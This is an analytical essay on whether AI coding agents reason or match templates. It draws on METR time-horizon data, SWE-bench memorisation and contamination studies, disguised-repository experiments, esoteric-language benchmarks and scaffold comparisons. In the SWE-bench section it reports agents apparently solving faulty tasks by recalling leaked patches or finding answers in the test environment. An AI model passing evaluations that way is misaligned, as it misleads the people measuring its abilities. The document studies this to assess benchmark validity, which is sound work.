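An agent that completes a week's work would have been hard to reconcile with early versions of the compounding argument. In METR's measurements, "a week" means the time the work would take a person.

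### How accurately METR knows the human times

In version 1.1, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The first version had measured times for 6 of 14 such tasks, so the number of measurements did not grow with the number of long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks across the whole suite have estimated rather than measured times.

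Even the measured times are uncertain, since they come from a few people who differ in speed, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much this matters. Allowing for the uncertainty widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. If METR's professionals are systematically faster or slower than the experts they represent, by as much as such people typically differ from each other, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 12 hours could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

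The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that gets larger or smaller with task length can change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data cannot rule this out. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short, and the best models have improved faster than the chart indicates.

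So the trend is more trustworthy than any single measurement. But the trend matters less to the pattern-matching thesis than what longer tasks require of an agent that shorter ones do not.

### Ten times longer is not always harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from which of 26 AI models could solve it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners judge a question's difficulty by who gets it right.

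The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI models than one that takes three. Outside that range, the curve is close to METR's straight line. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, on all twelve measures they used. Horizon estimates changed most for models from the time of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two approaches nearly agree for the strongest models.

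Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model, without converting it back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore show the growth in ability well, but in a doubtful unit.

The flat stretch may partly reflect how people spend their time. METR explains that agents are fast partly because they often write code in one go and have to look up fewer things. A person may need twenty minutes for a task because they spend fifteen finding the right function in the documentation. A model that learned the documentation in training can skip that search. If this is common, human time partly measures how much a person has to look up, and a model can complete such a task because it remembers more, with no more inference than a three-minute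 task requires. Nobody has broken down the human times in this way, so this remains a guess.

The flat stretch also makes it harder to estimate human times without timing anyone. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a straight line between difficulty for AI models and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, then uses it to estimate human times on other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Many SWE-bench repairs take roughly 2 to 30 minutes, and difficulty barely changes over that range, so a task's difficulty does little to narrow down its human time.

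Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason in principle why the line should continue beyond the tasks they studied, which take up to 30 hours. The line could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, among week-long tasks.

### Tasks that an agent always or never completes

An agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length may have an even chance on every task, or it may always succeed on half of them and always fail on the other half. Under the compounding argument, failures come from slips that could happen on any run, which suggests the first pattern. METR found something closer to the second. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

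Under Ord's half-life model, if GPT-5 had the same constant risk of failure per minute on every task, with a half-life of 137 minutes, it would have a 63% chance of completing a 90-minute task and a 40% chance of completing a three-hour one. Six runs on the same task would then all end the same way only 3% to 7% of the time, but they actually did so about two thirds of the time.

The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Across all the models and tasks in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% would have done so if the runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the true chance of success on every task. Even this expected figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

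Zhao's test with repeated runs also applies if the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks. In that case, an agent's ordinary horizon should be four times the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Merlet Echavarría, whom Zhao cites, found that in METR's data it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times that length on average. If the runs are independent and the mix of hard and easy tasks is about the same at every length, this means agents repeat their successes more reliably than constant risk allows.

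The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is much weaker evidence, because it varies too much with the details of the curve fitting to settle whether the risk is constant. If the risk were constant and the same everywhere, the ratio would be 3.1. METR's first figures for GPT-5 give 5.5, but a steeper curve that Zhao fitted to GPT-5's results in the same data release gives about 3.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the earlier figures that Ord used give 3.9. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, and its figures from that month, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes, were about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 2.75.

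Similar evidence comes from *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which compares a constant-risk curve with METR's logistic curve on Project Euler, a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves rank the models almost identically and give horizons of similar size. The study concludes that horizons summarise results on one benchmark and do not measure a mechanism.

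Agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, which is evidence against the idea that long tasks defeat them mainly through accumulated bad luck. But this consistency is compatible with template matching. A template matcher would fail on every run of a task that contains a step outside its stored templates, and would succeed on every run of other tasks, apart from careless slips. This is roughly the pattern METR found.

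A system that reasons could produce the same pattern. It might lack a fact the task requires, or be able to track only so many dependencies, and neither limit changes between runs. A chess player who can calculate five moves ahead will solve some puzzles every time and others never. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what the failed third have in common, and METR's report does not include that information.

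### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work. Each task is self-contained, has a stated goal and is scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. According to METR, agents in the original paper did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. METR also found that time horizons grew exponentially in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

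In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own study of video-understanding tasks, which found a low correlation between the two, and a similar finding by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of labour-market tasks. The close relation between length and difficulty in METR's software tasks may be specific to software.

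Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark tasks and real work is very large. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, estimated METR horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. These METR horizons were converted from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The employees' tasks also depend on knowledge of the company, which METR's tasks are designed not to require. Still, both ratios far exceed the factor of 2.3 that systematic errors in human timing might explain.

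Template matching could explain why agents do worse on messy tasks than on METR's clean ones. Developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. According to Newsroom America, this works best in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. METR's clean tasks resemble the tasks developers can train on, so a model could have learned templates for them and have none for messy tasks.

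But messy tasks differ from clean ones in feedback as well as familiarity. When no test can confirm a solution, the agent loses a way of noticing its mistakes, and that would hurt a system that reasons too. Separating the two effects would require testing agents on unfamiliar tasks with good automatic feedback, or on familiar tasks without it.

### Whether length stands for novelty or depth

Success at longer tasks could be evidence against template matching because a longer task may be deeper, meaning that more of its steps depend on earlier results, or because it may contain more that is new.

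METR's choice of tasks gives some assurance that its long tasks are deep. METR excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule also excludes the long sums of Sinha and colleagues, since several people could add parts of the list at the same time. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, which is deep and requires the person or agent to remember what has already failed. However, the rule would also allow a long series of routine steps that must be done in order, such as setting up a server from a standard guide.

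The measurements provide less assurance that the tasks are novel. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, for open-source models, uses only providers that retain no data, so success is less likely to come from recalling a specific task than it is on a public benchmark. But a private task can closely resemble public code. METR selects tasks for their length and for how clearly it can score them, and a task that takes a person a day may pose a new problem or may just be large and ordinary.

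Task length is therefore a fair proxy for depth in this suite but a poor one for novelty. The growth of the horizon is still some evidence against the template view. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of roughly 200 in three years. If unfamiliar steps occur at a steady rate per minute of human time, and each one makes a template matcher fail, then that rate must have fallen about 200-fold. If we count only the growth above 30 minutes, because of the flat stretch, the fall is still 24-fold.

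A sceptic may accept this and reply that the models learned templates from the enormous number of programming tasks in their training. That is possible, but the templates would have to cover nearly every step of a day's debugging on code the model had not seen. Templates that general begin to look like the general methods programmers use.

Researchers could learn more from METR's data about whether agents reason if they labelled each task for novelty and depth as well as length. The public data for version 1.1 contain about 24,000 runs but lack these two labels. To rate novelty, programmers could search the code published before a model's training ended and judge how closely anything in it resembles the solution. To measure depth, the people whom METR times could record their decisions, and the label would be the length of the longest chain in which each decision needed the result of the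 one before.

The most informative comparison would be among tasks of similar length, such as those between 90 minutes and three hours that GPT-5 either always or never completed. If agents only match templates, they should fail unfamiliar tasks, even those with few dependent steps, and complete familiar ones, even those with many. If agents reason but can follow only a limited number of dependent steps, they should fail the tasks with the most dependent steps, and novelty should matter much less among tasks with the same number. If agents fail because of occasional slips, failures should rise with the total number of steps and vary from run to run, but METR's results already make it doubtful that slips are the main cause.

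Zhao proposes an experiment that varies the length of one task instead of comparing different tasks. Researchers would cut the task off at several points, so that the agent sometimes does only the first half hour and sometimes the whole task, and would run each version repeatedly. They could also plant errors to see whether the agent recovers. If failures appeared suddenly, always when the task first reached a particular step, that would suggest the agent cannot do something the step requires. Researchers could then replace that step with an equally deep but more familiar one to test whether the agent failed because the step was unfamiliar.

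## Repository issues: tests for remembered answers

No one has rated how novel METR's tasks are, but researchers know exactly what an agent might remember about a SWE-bench issue. Each issue has a patch that a human wrote, and most of these patches were public before companies collected the training data for today's models. Researchers can test for remembered patches by asking a model for the patch directly, giving agents issues too recent to be in the training data, or disguising a repository so that a remembered patch no longer fits.

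### Asking models for what they should not know

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the name of its project, and asked which file needed changing. The models had no access to the code or a list of files, but OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

A programmer who had worked on Django for years could often do the same, so this figure alone does not show that o3 remembered the fixes. Liang and colleagues therefore collected 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects such as pandas and PyTorch. Excluding issues whose text mentions a file path or an import, o3 answered correctly for 70% of the Verified issues, 50% of the newer ones and 47% of those from other projects. Knowing a project's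 layout should help about as much with new issues as with old ones, so the 20-point gap between the Verified and newer issues suggests that o3 remembered particular issues, unless the newer ones are harder to locate in the code.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the human patch had changed and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token runs in the output that matched the real code. For Claude Opus 4, it was 35% on Verified, 18% on the newer issues and 14% on other projects. But most of each function existed before the repair, so a high score mainly shows that the model remembers the project's code. To look for memory of the repair itself, they compared each output with the function before and after the patch. The Claude models' versions were slightly closer to the repaired function on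 Verified, while most models' versions were closer to the faulty one on the newer issues.

OpenAI used a more aggressive method, giving GPT-5 the human patch for each Verified task and fifteen turns to prompt another model for the details. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's identifier, reproduced the issue and the patch for one Django bug, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from code that another patch had deleted. OpenAI published these as examples and gave no overall rate. They show that the models store some of the answers, but not how often an agent uses those answers when it fixes a bug without another model prompting it for them.

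### Successes that are hard to explain without memory

Better evidence that agents use what they remember comes from tasks where the issue omits something the hidden tests require. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests require a new parameter named "edit_only", which the issue never asks for. GPT-5.2 could hardly have deduced that name from the issue, and its written working mentions that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

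The highest scores on SWE-bench Verified also suggest that agents remember some answers. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, and they found that 82 of them (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. An agent that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on a leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, so it must have solved at least 67 of the faulty tasks.

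An agent can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires. One pylint test requires a function called "get_annotation", which is a natural name for what it does. But it would be surprising if an agent guessed correctly on four fifths of such tasks. More likely, the model remembered many of the fixes or found them in the test environment. Whatever share of a 70% score comes from recall, the share is probably larger for the points above 84%.

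### Setting aside the leaked patches

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure how much leaked patches raise the scores. They started from the fact that developers usually gather training code by copying each repository in its current state. A model therefore trains on a patch from 2019 if it is still in place when the developer makes the copy, but the patch may never enter the training data if the maintainers have already rewritten or removed it.

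Wu and colleagues first tested whether a model had trained on a repository. They gave it the openings of distinctive snippets that recur in the repository's code and counted how often it completed them exactly. Every closed model they tested appeared to have trained on every repository. They then searched the last version of each repository before the model's training cutoff and dropped every task whose patch was still there. For the Claude 4 models, this left 174 of the 500 Verified tasks.

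Success rates fell on the tasks that remained after filtering, but much less for newer models. The relative loss was 42.5% for a model from 2023 and 5.2% for the best entry of 2025. The ten leading entries in October 2025 all lost between 5% and 12%. They lost more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours, which would matter for claims about long tasks, but only 21 to 25 such tasks remained. The top entry solved 19 of 42 before filtering and 9 of 25 after, so two more successes would have almost closed the gap.

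These losses may understate the role of memory, because a patch that is no longer in the code can still appear in an old discussion or in copies of the benchmark. They may also overstate it if maintainers tend to rewrite the code that is hardest to get right.

Wu and colleagues also found that agents often failed tasks whose patches were probably in their training data. All ten leading entries failed the same 30 of these tasks. In 16 of the 30, the agents misjudged where the bug was. One task needed a one-line repair to a function in Django, but the model changed a different function.

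Some successes require neither a remembered patch nor much reasoning, because the issue text contains or hints at the solution. Of 61 tasks that all ten entries solved without a leaked patch, 21 had issues that hinted at the solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Aleithan and colleagues, which found the complete solution in the issue text for about a third of 251 patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4.

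### Issues filed after training ended

SWE-rebench avoids leaked answers by collecting new GitHub issues every month. Andriushchenko (2026), who published its dataset, says its makers take issues from after the models' training cutoffs and filter them for quality and difficulty. The February 2026 set has 57 tasks from 46 projects. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, solved an average of 65.3% of the tasks per attempt.

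This result rules out instance recall as a general explanation of the agents' success. At the illustrative 3% success rate that the earlier table gave for recall, Opus 4.6 would have solved about two of the 57 tasks, but it solved about 37. Its results also varied little between runs. In five attempts at each task, it solved 34 tasks every time, 17 never and six some of the time, which resembles the pattern in METR's data.

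Most models score lower on the fresh tasks than on Verified. Opus 4.6 scored 78.2% on Verified, according to the Vals AI leaderboard, and 84% of that on the fresh tasks. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 75.0% to 52.5%, which is 70% of its Verified score, while Kimi K2 Thinking fell only from 60.2% to 57.4%, which is 95%. The two benchmarks differ in several other ways, so these drops may not measure how much of the models' success depended on memory.

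Almost half of Verified comes from Django. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, counted 231 Django issues among the 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the benchmark as mostly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories. The fresh tasks cover many more projects, so a programmer who knew Django well would also do worse on them. Changes in method have the opposite effect on the comparison. In February 2026 SWE-rebench removed its limit of 80 steps per task. It also began telling agents, for some tasks, the names of the functions that the tests call, which removes one kind of unfair failure that Verified still has.

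SWE-bench Live also keeps adding recent issues. Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks limited to new issues stay small and miss some of the kinds of bug found in large, old projects.

SWE-bench Pro keeps some of its tasks private. According to the software company Tessl, it has 1,865 long tasks from public, held-out and commercial codebases. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, after finding fewer signs of leakage there and no model that could reproduce a complete patch, but the recommendation did not last. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken. The public tasks could also have entered the training data of any model trained after the benchmark came out, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much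 from exposure to the tasks. Only scores on the private tasks could show that, and the 80.3% doesn't include them.

Comparing scores across benchmarks can't show how much agents remember, because the tasks differ in difficulty as well as age. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on Verified, but Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that it scored 62.1% on the company's Senior SWE-Bench. Memory is unlikely to explain that whole gap. A cleaner comparison would keep the tasks the same and change only what the agent might recognise.

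### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues ran this comparison in September 2026, beginning with their own test of what the models recalled. Human experts split each Verified issue into pieces, ordered from vague to specific, and showed a model the task's identifier and a few more pieces each round. After every round, they checked whether the model had produced correct details that the prompt did not contain. For each model, they found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the issues. On more than 18%, the model recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests. The larger figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function. General knowledge of the project might explain those cases, but it is much harder to explain recalled patch lines or test details that way.

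The researchers then changed how each task looks to the agent, in four ways:

- A language model rewrites the issue in different words, and a second model checks that no requirement has gone missing.
- A translation layer gives new names to the project's own files, classes and functions. Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", and every other name containing "Query" would then contain "Ledger". When the agent uses a new name in a command, the layer restores the old one before the command runs. Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries stay the same.
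- A program shuffles the order of functions, classes and methods within a file, wherever the order has no effect.
- A language model rewrites the code around the fault so that it does the same thing in a different way, bug included.

Shuffling and rewriting apply only to code that the human patch touches. To make sure neither altered the task, Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on every changed version and kept only those where the tests for the bug still failed and the others still passed. Human reviewers also checked 100 examples of each kind of change.

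The agents used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and could take up to 250 actions per task. The table gives pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. Chen and colleagues averaged it over three differently disguised versions of each task. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The last column is the score under full disguise divided by the original score.

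| Model | Original | Renaming only | Full disguise | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 75% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered DeepSeek's score as much as the full disguise did, and it accounted for 7.4 of the 8.4 points that GPT 5.1 lost. Rewording the issue made no difference to either OpenAI model's score and lowered DeepSeek's by 2.0 points. The agents were therefore not relying on the exact wording of a familiar issue to recall its patch.

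The disguise also led the agents to take between 62% and 116% more actions. In the two models for which Chen and colleagues broke down the increase, more than four fifths of the extra actions went into finding and reading code, and the rest went into editing and testing.

### One Django bug in two versions

Some Django fields have a fixed list of options, each with a stored value and a readable label. For a field called "foo", Django creates a method named "get_foo_display" that returns the label. A user reported that if a programmer had already written a method with that name, Django overwrote it.

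In the original repository, the agent listed the files, searched Django's model code for the method's name and found the right file at once. It saw there that Django adds its own method without checking whether one already exists. It looked briefly at a related file and added the missing check. The run took 37 actions.

In the disguised repository, the generated methods had names like "render_foo_label", and the file that creates them was in a folder called "storage_engine". The agent listed all the Python files, looked through the directories and searched both the source and the tests for anything to do with display. After finding the code, it read the surrounding logic and the configuration files and built a small reproduction of the bug to confirm what the renamed parts did. It took 217 actions to reach the same patch.

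The agent knew where things were in Django's code and used that knowledge when it could. It could also manage without it, but that took about six times as much work. The identical patch is harder to interpret. The agent may have worked out the repair again from the disguised code, or it may have remembered that Django's fix was to check for an existing method and spent the 180 extra actions looking for where to put the check.

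### What the lost successes measure

GPT-4's planning collapsed when Kambhampati renamed the blocks, while the agents here kept between 75% and 92% of their successes. A system whose templates depend on familiar names should have done much worse. But a perfect reasoner, by the working definition given earlier, would have lost none of its successes when only irrelevant details changed.

The names in a program do carry some information, however. A reader can infer from "QuerySet" that the class holds the results of a query, while "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting. Renaming therefore removes accurate information and adds some that is misleading. It would presumably slow human programmers too, and perhaps make them fail more often, but the study has no human comparison to measure this. Some evidence suggests that models are affected in this way. When Chen and colleagues had agents answer questions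 about three other repositories, a task with no patch to remember, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7.

Chen and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with 110 issues that SWE-rebench had collected after GPT-5.4-mini's release. If the disguise simply made code harder to understand, it should have lowered the model's success rate on these issues too. The model solved only 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. But this was a single model, and a loss as large as the one on Verified would have left it with 14 or 15 solved issues. Chance could easily hide a difference that small.

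The action counts from the same experiment are more convincing, because all 110 issues contribute to them. GPT-5.4-mini took 8% more actions when the fresh issues were disguised, compared with 76% more on Verified. Among the fresh issues, the increase was larger in old and widely used projects, so familiarity with famous repositories explains much of the extra work on Verified. But familiarity with a repository is different from memory of a fix. A programmer who knows where Django keeps its field code still has to repair the bug. The disguise removes both kinds of help, so we cannot attribute every success lost under disguise to instance recall.

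The remaining successes are not all free of recall either. The disguise makes the text of a remembered patch useless, but an agent could still apply the idea behind the patch under the new names.

The agents in this study also did less work than they could have. GPT-5.4-mini read about 66,000 tokens per task before the disguise and solved 46.8%. On the Vals AI leaderboard, with the same scaffold, it used 1.76 million tokens per task and solved 73.0%. GPT 5.1 solved 44.6% in the study and 69.8% on the leaderboard. An agent that stops early depends more on knowledge of where to look. DeepSeek, which explored much more than either OpenAI model, lost the smallest share of its successes. Some of the losses may come from the limit of 250 actions, since the Django bug took 217. Three of the four models are small, cheap versions, and none is among the strongest of 2026, so the loss for the best agents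 is unknown.

### Instance recall shrinks and template matching adapts

Instance recall still explains some of agents' success on SWE-bench Verified. For the better agents, leaked patches and familiar repositories together seem to account for roughly 5% to 25% of successes, judging by the losses that Wu and Chen and their colleagues measured, and the share is larger in the highest scores. But agents also often solve fresh issues, for which they have no stored answer. Recall therefore weakens a Verified score as evidence of reasoning, but far from completely.

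These tests are much weaker evidence against template matching, because a fresh issue may still be of a familiar kind. "Check whether something exists before overwriting it" is a standard repair that works for last month's bugs as well as those of 2019, and whether the method is called "display" or "label". The disguised repositories do rule out a crude form of the view, in which the stored templates depend on particular names and layouts. The templates must be abstract enough for an agent to recognise where they fit in code with misleading names. To test the view more severely, researchers need problems whose solutions look unlike anything common in the training data.

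### Unfamiliar programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) looked for such problems in programming languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. GitHub has 2,028 repositories tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, compared with about 685,000 tagged Python, so a model has had few examples of either language to learn from.

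The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% in any of the five unusual languages, although the prompts included the language's documentation. Worked examples barely helped, and letting the models see the results of their programs and try again up to five times helped only a little. GPT-5.4, for instance, never got above 6.2% in Brainfuck. Since the algorithms were the same as in Python, this looks like strong evidence for template matching.

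Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra repeated the test with agents for *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026). They used the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out one whose interpreter was too slow. The agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and keep their work from one problem to the next. They could submit up to three answers per problem to hidden tests, and learned only how many tests each answer had passed. GPT-5.4 now solved 98.8% of the Brainfuck problems and averaged 99.7% across the four languages. Its earlier failure therefore showed only what it could do in a few short exchanges.

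The strongest agents rarely wrote Brainfuck by hand. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Python let the agent name memory cells and reuse arithmetic that is very easy to get wrong in raw Brainfuck. The prompt did not suggest this method. When Sharma and colleagues forbade it, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

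The agents turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one by working in Python, the language they know best. A sceptic can rightly point out that this let them avoid writing in the unfamiliar language directly, that the problems are textbook exercises, and that programmers have published tools that generate Brainfuck. But turning unfamiliar problems into familiar ones is also a large part of what people do when they reason, and the agents' translation had to obey Brainfuck's rules at every step.

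An experiment with weaker agents suggests that the translation was the hard part. Sharma and colleagues gave these agents a written description of the strategy, but it hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. When the agents also received working helper code that contained no solutions to the problems, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7. If the strong agents had only needed to remember that the method existed, describing it to the weaker ones should have closed more of the gap.

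The results in Shakespeare are harder to explain as template matching. Programs in that language are often short or regular enough to write directly, and GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems. It can't have learned many solution schemas from 11 public repositories. Even if the schemas are general algorithms that the agent can express in any language, it must also be applying the rules of a language it has hardly seen. Combining known rules to fit a new problem meets most of the working definition of reasoning. The problems don't test whether the agent can devise an algorithm itself, because they all have standard solutions.

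The thesis may also be true of some agents and false of others. The six agents in the second study all scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores in the unfamiliar languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5, which came last in those languages, had scored 76.8% on Verified, only 1.4 points below GPT-5.4. An agent can evidently do well on familiar Python projects with little ability to adapt to a new language, so success on Verified is weak evidence of how well an agent would perform far from its training data.

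GPT-5.4's improvement also lends some support to the system-level reply. The same model's score in Brainfuck rose from 6.2% at best to 98.8% once it had files, an interpreter and room to experiment.

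## Experiments that separate the model from its scaffold, retries and verifier

When GPT-5.4 worked on Brainfuck as an agent, it gained a scaffold, retries and a verifier together, so on the system-level reply any of them could explain the result. The scaffold may have supplied a method the model lacked, enough retries may have produced a right answer by luck, or the verifier may have picked the few right answers out of many wrong ones. Researchers can test these explanations by changing one part of the system while keeping the model the same.

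### The same model in different scaffolds

The best evidence for crediting the scaffold comes from older models. The choice of scaffold changed GPT-4's score about tenfold, and one of the most successful designs of 2024 gave the model little room to act as an agent. In *Agentless*, by Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), the model followed a fixed procedure, narrowing the search from files to functions to lines and then writing about forty candidate patches. Ordinary software ran tests to discard bad candidates and chose the patch the model had produced most often. GPT-4o did better with this procedure, which people had planned, than when it chose its own steps. It scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in Agentless, while *Beyond Resolution Rates*, by Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), put it at 24.9% in SWE-agent.

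Newer models need much less scaffolding. The SWE-agent team later wrote mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop of about 100 lines of Python whose only tool is the shell. The team reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it. SWE-bench keeps a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in this loop, to compare models rather than whole systems. On the Vals AI leaderboard, a dozen models in the middle of the table score between 78% and 83% in the same scaffold. The loop passes text back and forth and contains no knowledge of debugging, so any method these agents follow must come from the model or the prompt.

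Success rates differ greatly between models that use the same scaffold. DeepSWE is a benchmark of programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, so no project contains the solutions. One task asks the agent to add a step size to array and string slicing in a small programming language. Every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 58% and Gemini 3 Flash 5%. The scaffold cannot explain the 65-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, because both models used the same one.

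Mehtiyev and Assunção studied the effects of changing the model and changing the scaffold in 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Within SWE-agent, changing the model moved the score by up to 51.5 points, from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows the results for the same model in different scaffolds.

| Model | Score in each scaffold | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
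| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent 33.6%, OpenHands 53.0% | 19.4 points |
| Kimi K2 | CodeSweep 53.4%, OpenHands 65.4% | 12.0 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent 66.6%, OpenHands 70.4%, EPAM-AI 76.8% | 10.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands 78.3%, Sonar 79.2% | 0.9 points |

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the gap between scaffolds shrank over three generations of Claude, from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then to 0.9. The trend is less clear than it appears, because the 3.8-point gap leaves out EPAM-AI, which beat SWE-agent by 10.2 points with the same model, and the 0.9-point gap comes from a different pair of scaffolds. Developers also submitted these runs at different times, so the scaffolds may have improved in between.

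Comparing agents' results task by task gives better evidence of the model's importance. The two agents built on Opus 4.5 had the same outcome on 93% of tasks. If each had succeeded at random at its own overall rate, their outcomes would have matched on about 67%. Agents that used SWE-agent with different models had the same outcome on only 47% to 85% of tasks, partly because some of those models solved far fewer tasks than others.

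GPT-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet worked differently when they attempted the same Django bug in SWE-agent, though they took a similar number of actions (36 and 37). The repair takes one line, which stops a formatting function from losing precision on decimal numbers. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times before submitting.

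SWE-agent's prompt recommends that order of work, which might explain Claude's good habits. But GPT-4 didn't work that way in the same scaffold, and longer instructions add little for a strong model. SWE-agent's prompt has about 350 characters, while the OpenHands prompt has 5,602 and sets out an eight-phase workflow. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agents averaged 18.2 checking actions per run in SWE-agent and 20.0 in OpenHands. These results don't show that the model would check its work without any prompting.

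### Commercial scaffolds on long tasks

Success at long tasks might still depend on elaborate scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, argues that much of the recent improvement in real work came from Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. METR had tested both products, although the post claims that it missed the improvement by testing models only in its own software.

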